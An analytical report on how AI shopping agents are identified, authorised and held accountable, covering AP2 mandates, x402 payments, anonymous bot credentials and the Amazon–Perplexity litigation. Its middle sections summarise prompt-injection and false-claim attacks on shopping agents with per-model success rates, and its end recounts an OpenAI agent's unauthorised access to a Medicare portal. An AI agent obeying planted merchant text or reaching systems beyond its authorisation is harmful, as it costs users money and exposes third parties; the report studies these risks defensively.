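The x402 signature shows that whoever held the wallet's key authorised a five-cent payment. The server can accept it without Ana's name, an account or any sign that a person was involved. This is reasonable for the sale of a report, and it helps explain how x402 could reach a reported 75 million transactions in 30 days. An airline needs the passenger's name anyway, and an anonymous payment would not let it show that the passenger had agreed to pay.

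A payment that doesn't name the payer can still have a record of consent. The AP2 project includes sample code in which mandates from a user who isn't present authorise an x402 payment. The mandates supply the evidence about the user, and the payment itself can stay as it is.

### What the records prove, and to whom

| Record | What it proves | To whom | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 Checkout Mandate | An accepted key approved this basket, or limits that it meets | Merchant | The agent and the merchant |
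| AP2 Payment Mandate | An accepted key approved this payment, or limits that it meets | Wallet, card network and payment processor | The agent and these three companies |
| Visa's signed request | An agent approved by Visa sent the request | Merchant | The merchant, if it logs the request |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | An identified cardholder gave instructions that cover the purchase | Cardholder, merchant and card issuer | Shared among the same parties |
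| ACP payment token | The agent may pay up to a set amount in one checkout | Merchant and its payment provider | The merchant keeps the checkout record |
| x402 signed payment | The holder of a wallet key authorised this payment | The service selling something, or its facilitator | The service and the ledger that settled the payment |

Under AP2, only the agent and the airline are expected to have the Checkout Mandate, which shows what Ana bought. Her bank would have to ask one of them for it, and either could be a party to the dispute. AP2's designers say that an automatic way to retrieve the mandate would be very useful, but they left out of version 0.2 both how to retrieve it and how long to store it.

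### From a signature to consent

People often treat a signed mandate as proof that the user consented. The inference needs four premises:

1. The key that signed the mandate was Ana's.
2. Ana understood the text she approved.
3. The agent turned her wish into that text faithfully.
4. Nothing interfered with the agent, from her request to the purchase.

If all four are true, Ana consented to the purchase. The cryptography bears mainly on the first.

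Even the first premise is literally true only when Ana has her own credential. If the operator signs for her, the mandate is the operator's statement that she approved. That may satisfy an airline that has no dispute with either of them. It is weaker evidence if Ana claims that the operator's app never asked her, because the operator would be defending itself with its own statement. AP2 requires operators to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach, because an agent that could use the key could approve its own purchases.

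Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found a weakness that would help Max spend money on a stolen card. In AP2's reference code, the shopping agent supplies the fraud-risk data, and nobody checks where those data came from. If Max runs his own agent, it can report that the cardholder has already passed an extra check. The wallet and the payment processor may then skip that check, which is the only step Max could not complete. Aviv and colleagues recommend accepting such data only if they are inside the signed mandate or signed by an authorised source.

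The second premise depends on the approval screen. A line such as "one return flight to Lisbon, at most 400 euros" is easy to read, but a long list of flights, airlines and payment conditions is not. Ana's fingerprint shows that she approved the screen, even if she scrolled through it quickly. None of the security studies discussed here tested approval screens on real buyers.

### A 50-dollar request and an 80-dollar purchase

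Testing the third premise requires comparing the mandate with what Ana asked for. AP2 version 0.1 had a "prompt playback" field for the agent's plain-language understanding of her request. The mandates in version 0.2 define no such field, although the agent must still repeat its understanding to her before she leaves. AP2 also aims to keep her conversation private. Both choices are defensible, but they usually leave the best evidence of what she wanted in the operator's logs, outside the signed record.

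Aviv and colleagues built a test system, because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed, and showed how a mandate can differ from what the user asked for. In their example, a user asks for one camera for no more than 50 dollars and then leaves the agent to buy it. A component of the shopping agent compares each mandate with the user's request, but after a recent update it accepts explanations for a mismatch too easily.

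The merchant's terms state that the purchase may need up to 80 dollars of "headroom". The merchant's price tool returns a range of 50 to 80 dollars and no payee. The agent copies this into the mandate, which then allows charges of up to 80 dollars and does not restrict who may receive the money. The approval screen presents both as ordinary allowances for checkout. The user sees no warning and approves. Later the merchant charges 80 dollars for the same camera, and the charge passes every signature and limit check.

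The same sequence could turn Ana's limit of 400 euros into a mandate for 520. The wallet's check would then work correctly but use the wrong limit, so the price would pass. Keeping the limit outside the agent's control helps only if the limit was right when Ana approved it.

The scenario requires both a badly updated agent and a dishonest merchant, and Aviv and colleagues do not report how often it succeeds. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high, but the ratings describe severity rather than frequency. For this case, they recommend that the approval screen display the exact maximum and state plainly when the mandate names no payee. They also recommend that ordinary code reject any maximum above the one the user gave and never let a merchant's text justify a higher limit.

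### Experiments with planted text

Researchers have run the most experiments on the fourth premise. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on version 0.1 of AP2, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials with ordinary product descriptions, it ranked the products sensibly. When they planted an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted what the user had asked for. In ten more trials, a malicious user tried to talk the agent into revealing another customer's data and succeeded twice.

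This was a small test of one task and one model. A product ranked first may still not be bought, because a user who is present has to approve the basket.

Louck and colleagues therefore followed the attacks through to the purchase records. They used the unmodified sample code for version 0.2 and assumed an honest user and a dishonest merchant. The merchant controls the text about its products, the order in which it lists them and the contents of any basket it signs. They tried three kinds of attack:

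| What the merchant's text made the agent do | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Look up another customer's payment details | 50 | 90% |
| Put something in the basket that did not match the listing | 50 | 56% |
| Choose a dearer product because of a false factual claim | 90 | 73.3% |

The researchers ran three rounds, improving the wording after each, and the first two rates come from the last round. The first round's rates were 32% and 14%. The last round's higher rates show what a persistent attacker might achieve, so they are more relevant when a merchant can edit its own listings at will. All three rates are for small, cheap models in the Gemini Flash-Lite series, which AP2's sample agents use by default.

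The false claims worry Louck and colleagues most. A merchant might say that a cheaper product has been replaced by a more expensive one. This claim contains no instruction, so training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't help. The basket also matches the listing exactly. In Ana's case, a travel site could falsely report that a 300-euro fare had sold out, and the agent would buy one for 390. Every mandate would be valid. If Ana were present, she would see the true price of the flight she was buying, but not the cheaper flight.

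Larger models did not reliably resist the false claims. Across 17 versions of Google's models, the claims succeeded in 23.3% to 73.3% of trials, with rates of 61.9% and 67.1% for two of the larger Pro models. One of these two had at first appeared immune because the test cut off its answers before it named a product. The claims succeeded 41.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which often declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand or checked availability with the merchant.

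Models can learn to verify a merchant's claims. But an AP2 mandate does not identify the model that made the choice, and the signatures do not show a wallet whether that model is easily misled.

The researchers also tried false claims on Google's consumer assistant. It rejected the strongest claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all twelve when it read the same sentence on a web page. A page without the claim never changed its recommendation. With so few trials the exact rates are uncertain, but the contrast suggests that Google's filter checked what the user typed more closely than fetched content, which supplies most of a shopping agent's information.

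### What the spending limits catch

AP2's designers consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, and rely on the limits in the mandate to contain the damage. Louck and colleagues tested this defence by applying two of AP2's limits, an approved list of payees and a maximum price, to the results of attacks on 27 models.

The list of payees stopped all 634 attempts to redirect the payment. A maximum set at the displayed price stopped all 534 inflated prices, but it let through all 597 baskets with an unrequested extra because the extras did not change the total. AP2's limit on items, which requires the basket to match the approved list exactly, should catch an extra that appears as its own line. A merchant could avoid this check by bundling the extra into the product.

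These results support the designers' claim that limits can cap a loss. If Ana's mandate lists three airlines and sets a maximum of 400 euros, she cannot lose 4,000 euros to a stranger through a purchase made under it. The agent can still choose a worse flight within those limits.

Limits also have no effect unless someone fills them in, and the sample agent for users who are present leaves them empty. This is consistent with AP2's design, in which the user approves the basket instead, but it makes the user's attention the only safeguard. No limit in a mandate can prevent the lookup of payment details, because the lookup happens before any mandate exists. Louck and colleagues reported this flaw, and the protocol's vendor accepted it as a moderate-severity bug.

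### Valid steps that do not add up

Interference does not have to work through the agent's reasoning. Jiang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could intercept, repeat and reorder messages, and that the agent itself might misbehave. They modelled x402, ACP, AP2 and a fourth system, the Machine Payments Protocol, in Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of messages that break a stated rule. Many of their rules had this form:

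Effect(*γ*) at time *i* ⟹ Requirement(*γ*) at some earlier time *j* < *i*.

*γ* stands for the details that must stay the same, such as the payer, the amount and the flight. In Ana's purchase, the rule could mean that the airline may issue a ticket only if somebody has already paid for that same ticket. Under other rules, one payment credential could not cause two charges.

The study examined 86 cases, of which 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the method and 40 were new inconsistencies. Working demonstrations or tests against the protocols' code and data formats confirmed ten of the findings. Not all 40 inconsistencies would let someone steal money, since some concern rules that a specification leaves unstated and a careful company might enforce anyway. But they show that each company can check its own step correctly, including whether the mandate is valid, while the purchase as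 a whole departs from what the user authorised.

### Proposed defences

Debi and colleagues recommend filtering outside text before the agent reads it and checking sensitive actions in software that the language model cannot influence. The evidence for filtering is discouraging. Louck and colleagues built a text scanner as a secondary defence, and it wrongly rejected 12% of harmless examples in a stress test. When they had other language models rewrite the attacks, 79% of the instructions to alter a basket got past the scanner.

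Their main defence ignores the wording. It has three parts:

- **Payment details:** The agent can request details only for the session it is working in, so it cannot name another customer.
- **Basket:** Software records what the merchant displayed and rejects a basket with an unlisted item, a changed price or a wrong total.
- **Spending:** If the agent chooses something dearer than the cheapest product that meets the request, the user has to confirm it.

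In the tests, the first two parts stopped the attacks they were designed for and rejected no legitimate purchases. The third responds to false claims, which the basket check cannot detect. It prompted for confirmation of all 68 baskets that such claims had corrupted. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product where the user had stated no budget, but none of the eight where the user had stated one.

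Louck and colleagues present a stated budget as the way to avoid needless interruptions. This seems to leave a gap in the case they worry about. If Ana's budget of 400 euros counts as permission to spend up to 400, nobody would ask her about the 390-euro fare, and she would not find out about the 300-euro one. She could set a lower limit or name the exact flights, which would leave planted text little room to do harm. But she would first have to do much of the shopping herself to know what limit or flights to choose.

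## Anonymity, privacy and the power to refuse entry

Records that help an airline or a bank trace a purchase can also expose Ana's private life. A site operator who can reliably tell one agent from another can refuse the ones they dislike, including some that serve the public.

### What separate errands reveal together

Suppose Ana has a heart condition and is looking for a new job without telling her employer. Her agent applies for a job on a recruitment site, asks a clinic in Lisbon whether it could take over her treatment, and books a flight to the interview. Each site needs only part of this information.

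Flanagan warns that agents could make such errands easier to link. Two visits are linkable if somebody can tell that the same person is behind both, even without knowing her name. Data brokers already link people's browsing, but an agent's requests may also reveal the user's goal, her constraints and the decisions she was willing to hand over. Flanagan's example is a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a price limit and gets the traveller to an interview her employer doesn't know about. A service can recognise software as an agent without identifying its user, but Flanagan fears that the information that services exchange to establish trust in the agent will identify the user.

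Whether this happens to Ana depends on what her agent presents. The operator's signing address identifies only the company whose software visited the three sites. A session ID sent to all three would link the errands, and so would a delegation token signed with Ana's own key, since anyone can compare public keys. If the sites sold their records to the same data broker, the broker could match them with either one. The flight booking, which has to be in Ana's name, would then identify her in the other two records.

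A different identifier for each site would prevent this. The operator could keep the list that connects the identifiers, so several airlines could still report the same faulty session to it, but they couldn't compare their records on Ana. The operator would still know about the job, the heart condition and the flight, because it ran all three errands. Flanagan is warning about standards that engineers are still writing, and she cites no case in which services have linked a person's agents in this way.

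### Tokens that their issuer cannot recognise

An agent can avoid lasting identifiers by presenting a token that proves a single fact. Engineers developed Privacy Pass in 2018 to reduce the number of Cloudflare CAPTCHAs that users of Tor, an anonymity network, had to solve. A user solves one CAPTCHA, receives several tokens and later gives a site one of them instead of solving another CAPTCHA.

The issuer signs each token without seeing it. In one version, the issuer has a public key (*N*, *e*) and a private number *d*. Ana's browser picks a random token *t* and a random number *r*, and sends the issuer

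*b* = *H*(*t*) · *r*ᵉ mod *N*.

The issuer signs *b* and returns *b*ᵈ = *H*(*t*)ᵈ · *r* mod *N*. The browser divides by *r*, which leaves *H*(*t*)ᵈ, a valid signature on the token. The issuer has seen only *b*, and because *r* was random, *b* could have come from any token. The issuer therefore cannot recognise *t* later, even if the site shows it *t*.

Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, mostly for privacy relay services. They are less useful for limiting a misbehaving client, because if a client receives 100 tokens and causes trouble with the first, the site cannot cancel the other 99. Newer designs replace the bundle with one credential that the site can update each time the client uses it.

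### Anonymous Bot Authentication

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, apply this idea to bots and agents. Their draft is the rival to the signature scheme that the IETF group discussed in July. Suppose a small company runs Ana's agent:

1. The company registers with an **anchor**, an organisation that vets bots under a published policy. The anchor might check that the company legally exists or charge it 100 dollars.
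2. The anchor signs an **endorsement**, which the agent can use at any number of sites.
3. On its first visit to the airline, the agent sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the agent holds a valid endorsement from this anchor.
4. The airline's **moderator**, which can be the airline itself or a company working with it, checks the proof and issues a **credential** with a usage limit, say 100 requests.
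5. The agent presents the credential with later requests. The moderator checks that enough of the limit remains and returns an updated credential.

The zero-knowledge proof takes much more computing and data than the credential, so the agent sends the proof once and then relies on the credential.

The agent must not be able to collect a new credential whenever the old one runs out. The proof therefore includes a value called a nullifier, which can be written as

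*ν* = *F*(*k*, *m*, *w*),

where *k* is a secret belonging to the endorsement, *m* is the moderator's domain and *w* is the current time window. If the agent asks the airline for a second credential in the same window, *ν* is the same and the moderator refuses. At the clinic *ν* is different, so the clinic and the airline can't use it to match their visitors. Rescorla and Barnes note that the protocols they build on may not yet include *m*, which could stop an agent from using one endorsement at several sites.

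The credential holds a hidden number of credits, *c*. If a request costs *s* credits, the moderator learns only whether *c* ≥ *s*. The new balance is

*c*′ = *c* − *s* + *t*,

where *t* is now any refund the moderator allows. The moderator never sees *c*, so it can't recognise an agent by an unusual balance. Schlesinger, in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, points out two further advantages: only one request can use a credential at a time, and the moderator can revoke it by withholding the refund. The airline could thus cut off an agent that holds seats all night without learning which agent it was. If Max made a thousand copies of an agent with one endorsement, they would all share one allowance.

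This anonymity makes an agent's actions harder to attribute. The airline learns which anchor vouched for the agent, or only which group of anchors if several have equivalent rules, but not which of the anchor's clients is visiting. Rescorla and Barnes accept that their design can't support audits of a bot's behaviour or most lists of permitted and forbidden bots. If an agent pays with a stolen card, the airline can complain to the anchor, but neither can tell from the credential which client was responsible, even by working together. Credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries stolen passwords on many accounts, also becomes harder to detect.

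The rate limit is only as strong as the anchor's policy. A thousand endorsements at 100 dollars each would cost Max 100,000 dollars, probably more than he could make by reselling seats. At one dollar each, he might buy them. If the company uses one endorsement for all its customers, Ana and Max share an allowance, so cutting him off cuts her off too. According to the draft, it has not yet had significant security analysis.

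### Private Access Control Tokens

Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) on 22 June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Under PACT, any website that already knows a user could vouch for her based on something an attacker can't cheaply acquire in bulk, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number. Apple's similarly named Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, instead rely on the device's manufacturer to vouch for it. Mozilla (2026) objects that such systems would tie access to the web to expensive hardware from a few companies.

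Suppose Ana pays for a VPN. The VPN company acts as an anchor and gives her browser an endorsement. When she first visits an airline's website, the browser trades the endorsement for a credential from the airline's moderator. The moderator learns that the endorsement came from an anchor it trusts, but not which one. It then raises or lowers the credential's hidden allowance based on her behavior. If Ana had no endorsement, she would face a CAPTCHA or a login, as she would today.

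Ana's agent can carry the same credential. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes the underlying system, which Rescorla and Barnes also use. A site cannot tell from the credential alone whether Ana or her agent is visiting, and if the agent breaks the rules, Ana's access suffers. Alternatively, an operator can run its own anchor for its agents, and sites can decide whether to accept it.

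Cloudflare's announcement says the tokens can prove "a human is in the loop". That seems too strong, because Ana's agent could present her credential while she is asleep. The credential shows that an anchor once vouched for someone and that the credential is still in good standing.

PACT gives up more attribution than Anonymous Bot Authentication usually does, because it hides the anchor as well as the client. Schlesinger and colleagues intend this protection to hold even if anchors and moderators pool their records, so a court could not recover Ana's name from the credentials by ordering both to hand over their data. But if one moderator serves many sites, bad behaviour at one still reduces her access to all of them. Planted text that hijacked Ana's agent on a travel site could make it harder for her to reach the clinic. If she complained, the moderator would presumably have no file on her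 to correct.

Hiding the anchor also makes moderation harder. The moderator has to give every newcomer the same starting allowance, in practice one suited to the weakest anchor it trusts, and it can't easily tell which anchor is endorsing abusers. If Max collects *E* endorsements and can make *X* requests with each before the moderator cuts him off, he gets *X* × *E* requests. Mozilla proposes encrypted statistics that would score each anchor without exposing individual users, but the part of the architecture draft that should explain them is still a placeholder.

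Even with the tokens, sites can still link visits through network addresses, cookies and timing. For example, an agent that takes unusually long to answer a moderator's challenge has probably just obtained its credential. If the agent also signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, the site can narrow down its user to one operator's customers. The tokens could protect Ana while her agent reads vacancies or compares clinics, but not once it submits a job application or a medical form with her name on it.

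### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects to identification for a different reason. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026), a post that Techdirt republished, argues that the public benefits when anyone can use automated tools to read public pages. Journalists and watchdogs use them to investigate discrimination, researchers to find security flaws, and the Internet Archive to preserve pages that might disappear. Shoppers use them to compare prices, and people with disabilities use them to reach content.

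Noble accepts that AI bots can overload sites and supports Web Bot Auth's aim of protecting sites from aggressive traffic. But she objects to cryptographic identification of individual bots, because it would make it easier for sites to block competitors, dissidents and anyone who has not paid. If sites admitted only approved bots, they could demand licence fees that researchers, archivists and start-ups can't afford.

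A reporter who wants to find out whether an airline quotes some customers higher fares needs a program that looks like an ordinary customer. If the program signs its requests with the newspaper's key, the airline can recognise it and show it the low fares. Anonymous Bot Authentication would hide the newspaper's name, but the airline might still learn that the visitor was a bot, and Rescorla and Barnes list separate content for bots and humans among the uses they support. A volunteer's PACT credential would conceal the automation better, though its rate limit would restrict how many fares the reporter could check. An archive, by contrast, may be willing to give its name but needs a great many pages.

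Rescorla and Barnes share some of EFF's concern. They deliberately leave out some uses of identification so that sites can't easily discriminate against individual bots. This protects an archive from sites that would exclude it by name, but not from sites that refuse every bot or from an anchor that charges more than the archive can pay.

### Cloudflare as arbiter and vendor

The dispute over Cloudflare is about who decides which agents are acceptable. Agent Community complains that Cloudflare verifies the signatures, sets the policy and supplies the analytics, and that its vetted list is also a product it can sell. New and specialised agents start at a disadvantage if sites rely on one company's list. Agent Community still calls request signatures the right basic tool, but it wants a neutral directory that doesn't depend on any one verifier and a way for agents to carry terms and receipts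 between networks.

Cloudflare's role has grown in recent months. Its *BotBase for Operators* (2026) introduced a dashboard where operators declare how their bots use content. In September, *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) offered site owners Cloudflare tools to see who is visiting, decide who gets in and charge for access. In October, *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced a Cloudflare system that keeps checking whether listed bots obey robots.txt, a file that tells bots which pages to avoid, and whether they respond to status code 429, which tells a client to slow down.

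These checks address a weakness of signatures, since an operator can behave well until it is listed and then misbehave. They also give Cloudflare more discretion over who stays on the list. Because Cloudflare sells services to both sites and operators, its judgments can affect its own customers and competitors.

Cloudflare replies that Web Bot Auth, PACT and x402 are open standards that anyone can implement. Site owners can choose other identity and payment providers, and Cloudflare says its own products get no privileged path. In one post, it calls itself one option, "not the whole stack", but also says it sits in the middle "by design".

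The open signature format partly addresses the complaint, because an airline can move to another verifier without asking every operator to adopt a new format. It helps a start-up that Cloudflare has rejected less, because the start-up's signature still won't get it past Cloudflare at the many sites that stay. The start-up would benefit more if Cloudflare published its reasons for each rejection and allowed appeals to someone outside the company.

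Anonymous credentials might not reduce this concentration either. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that a large company hosting many sites could run its own anchor, and Schlesinger and colleagues concede that larger moderators have an advantage because they see more of each client's behaviour. Cloudflare itself warned in April that once people can prove facts anonymously, sites can start to require such proof. A site that accepts proof of a solved CAPTCHA today might later insist on proof of an Apple or Google account. Cloudflare's proposed test is whether anyone, anywhere, could build their own device and browser and still use the web.

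### When sites refuse unsigned agents

Supporters of Web Bot Auth can reply to EFF that signing requests is optional. The IETF's *WG Action*, the notice that created the working group, says only that bots "may want" to authenticate, and the signature draft advises sites to treat unsigned requests as they did before.

Sites also block bots without using signatures. Amazon relied on its conditions of use to keep Meta's Muse out because there was no user agent to name in robots.txt (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*). Reuters and Time block AI bots by default and admit only approved crawlers (Southern, 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*). Delta stops agents from booking tickets, and users have reported new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak (Neely, 2026, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*). A signature could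 get a customer's agent past a filter that has mistaken it for a scraper.

These examples show that signatures did not create sites' power to refuse entry. But cruder methods of blocking are easier to evade. A researcher whose IP address a site has blocked can sometimes return from another address, whereas a bot whose key is not on a site's approved list cannot forge a signature from a key that is. EFF is partly worried that signatures will make exclusion effective.

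Signing can also become compulsory without any change to the standard. Suppose an airline receives 1,000 unsigned visits a day that it recognises as automated. Of these, 100 come from customers' agents and are worth 2 euros each to the airline, while the other 900 are unwanted and cost it 20 cents each. Admitting them all brings in 200 euros and costs 180. If the agents behind 80 of the customer visits start signing, the 20 that remain unsigned bring in only 40 euros, while the unwanted visits still cost 180. The airline then has good reason to refuse unsigned agents, and the remaining customers' agents must sign or lose access, although their behaviour hasn't changed.

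The airline can apply this rule only to traffic it recognises as automated. People's browsers don't sign their requests, so the airline can't refuse every unsigned request. An agent working inside Ana's browser might still get through, and operators that dislike signing would have a reason to make their agents look more human. A strict rule could then leave the airline knowing less about agents than before.

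Commercial pressure also protects some agents from refusal better than others. Meta argues that a site that turns away a personal agent loses the customer using it, and Neely suspects that some sites refuse agents in order to bargain, since Yelp already admits agents that pay. A shopping agent's operator can therefore negotiate. A reporter or an archive brings no sales, so a site loses little by refusing them. Even if the standard keeps signing voluntary, sites may in practice require it of reporters and archives, and could still refuse them after they sign.

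### Which purposes require a name

| The site's purpose | What it has to know | Does it need a name? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit requests | Whether this client is within its limit | No |
| Charge for pages | Whether the payment has arrived | No |
| Offer agents a simpler page | Whether the visitor is an agent | No |
| Permit or ban particular agents | Whether this is the same agent or operator as before | A lasting pseudonym is often enough |
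| Control fraud | Which visits, accounts and cards belong together | Sometimes |
| Recover a loss | Who can pay or answer in court | Yes, at least once there is a dispute |

Fraud control is the hardest case to classify. A rate limit can stop Max from testing 10,000 stolen cards, but not from using one. To catch him, the airline has to connect his card, his account and his earlier bookings. An identifier specific to the airline's site, such as Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, may be enough for that, without one that the clinic and the recruitment site also receive.

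Liability requires a name, but the airline does not need it from the start. A trusted intermediary could hold Ana's name and release it in a dispute, as Chan and colleagues suggested for agent IDs. PACT does not allow this, because its designers want users to stay hidden even when the other parties cooperate. So an airline that uses PACT must collect a name separately before it sells a ticket.

The airline could use a scale of identity like the one Cloudflare proposed, asking for an anonymous credential to search fares, an account to hold a seat, and a name and a mandate to buy. The clinic could let Ana's agent read about treatments anonymously and ask for her name when it books an appointment. If somebody copied the airline's whole fare list slowly enough to stay under the limit, the airline could not identify them from the credentials.

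## From an identified agent to someone who answers for it

Attribution means tracing an act to the agent, operator or user behind it. Accountability also requires that an identifiable party has to explain the act and that someone can make that party bear the consequences. If an airline traces a fraudulent booking to Max, it has attributed the booking, but Max is accountable only if a court, a bank or his operator can make him repay the money or penalise him in some other way.

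If Max lives in a country whose courts won't hear the airline's claim, the airline may know who cheated it and still recover nothing. Ana's bank may refund a payment made with her stolen card even if nobody ever finds the thief or makes them answer for the theft.

Komaitis and Chowdhury worry about actions that pass through a chain of agents, platforms and tools. They warn that "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice" if outsiders can't see into the chain.

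### Five premises

The argument that identifying agents makes someone accountable for them needs five premises:

1. An investigator can trace the act to an ID.
2. The ID leads to a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that others can sue.
3. Records show what the user authorised and what the agent did.
4. A rule in law or contract assigns responsibility for the act.
5. A body with power over the responsible party can enforce the rule.

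The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. If each premise held in 90% of disputes, independently of the others, all five would hold in about 59% (0.9⁵). Perfect tracing would raise that figure only to about 66% (0.9⁴).

| Premise | What the protocols supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing to an ID | Signed requests and session IDs | A reason for agents to use them |
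| A legal person | A domain name, and in some designs a named accountable entity | Identity checks, company registers and court orders |
| Records | Delegation tokens, mandates and receipts | A duty to keep logs and hand them over |
| A rule | Evidence to which a rule can refer | Statutes, contracts and card-network rules |
| Enforcement | Ways to block a key or cancel a token | Courts, regulators and card networks |

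The protocols do provide one sanction themselves, since a site can block an agent it recognises. That may be enough for an agent that holds seats overnight and never pays, but it doesn't get anyone's money back.

Sometimes a clear rule makes the protocols unnecessary. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Nobody needed an agent ID, because the chatbot was on the airline's own website. Agents like Ana's are harder because they come from outside the business they deal with.

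### Must a shopping agent identify itself?

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over the assistant in Perplexity's browser, Comet, which can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves, and in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. According to the letter, Amazon detected and blocked the assistant in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant.

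Amazon argued that it needed to know when an agent was shopping to monitor the agent, restrict harmful conduct and protect customers' data. It pointed to reports that planted text and phishing pages could fool Perplexity's Comet browser. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) reported that Perplexity said Amazon's demand was bullying and threatened users' choice of assistant.

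Both companies had a commercial reason for their position. Amazon had already told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, so an assistant that identified itself would have made itself easy to block. A duty to identify oneself is much easier to accept when the site has promised to admit agents that comply.

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop the assistant from shopping on Amazon while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold about a week later, before it took effect, and set it aside on 4 August.

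The appeals court's reasoning depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person". The court reasoned that the user accesses Amazon through her own computer, so Perplexity does not. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of a criminal statute could expose ordinary users of agents to prosecution. EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result as legally and technically correct.

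The ruling did not decide whether Comet has to identify itself. The court limited its holding to "access" under the hacking law, left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes further than the ruling by describing retailers as facing agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The court ruled on a preliminary order under two statutes, and retailers can still block agents by technical means.

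Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In the latest reported step, Amazon changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

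Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, complaining among other things that Muse did not identify itself while browsing. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which she said respect a business's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect, because a travel agency usually sells tickets under its own agreement with the airline, whereas Comet works inside the customer's account. Meta began signing a small share of Muse's requests three weeks later. Signatures could resolve the complaint about identification, but Amazon also wants to be able to refuse agents that identify themselves.

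Amazon traced the assistant to Perplexity without a signature, though a signature would have saved it repeated detective work. Its difficulty was legal. If the user is the one who accesses the site, Amazon's claim under the hacking law would be against its own customers, whom it has little wish to sue. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a company that does enough to help its users may become the legally relevant actor, though nobody yet knows how much is enough. An agent that runs in its operator's data centre seems closer to that threshold than one in the user's browser.

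A site can use an open protocol to enforce a private rule, as Amazon could if Comet signed its requests. Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, however, presents the dispute as a choice between platforms' private rules and open protocols for identity and delegation.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

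Documents released by the government show where the time went. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Interval | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to 12 August, by which date OpenAI had documented it | 54 days | Detection by the agency, or faster review at OpenAI |
| From then to OpenAI's email to the agency | 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
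| From the email to the agency's first look at it | About 36 hours | An emergency contact that staff watch at all hours |
| From the email to word reaching the prime minister's office | Nine days | A rule for passing reports on within government |

An agent ID could have helped only with the first interval. The model was for internal use and still in training, and it lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent, but those signatures don't cover traffic from a training run. OpenAI would have had to attach an ID to everything leaving its network, at a point the agent couldn't control.

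Even then, the agency would have had to notice something wrong before it looked up the ID, and it seems not to have noticed. After it received the email, it took until 15 September to confirm that the weakness existed. If it had spotted the visit in June, a session ID would have let OpenAI go straight to the run responsible. Instead, OpenAI found the run in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs.

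A reporting duty would have made more difference to the second interval. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from 12 August, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Such a deadline can't start until the company discovers the incident, so a reporting law also needs to include some duty to look for incidents. The law's definition of an incident matters too. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, but its definition concentrates on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks and probably would not have covered this breach.

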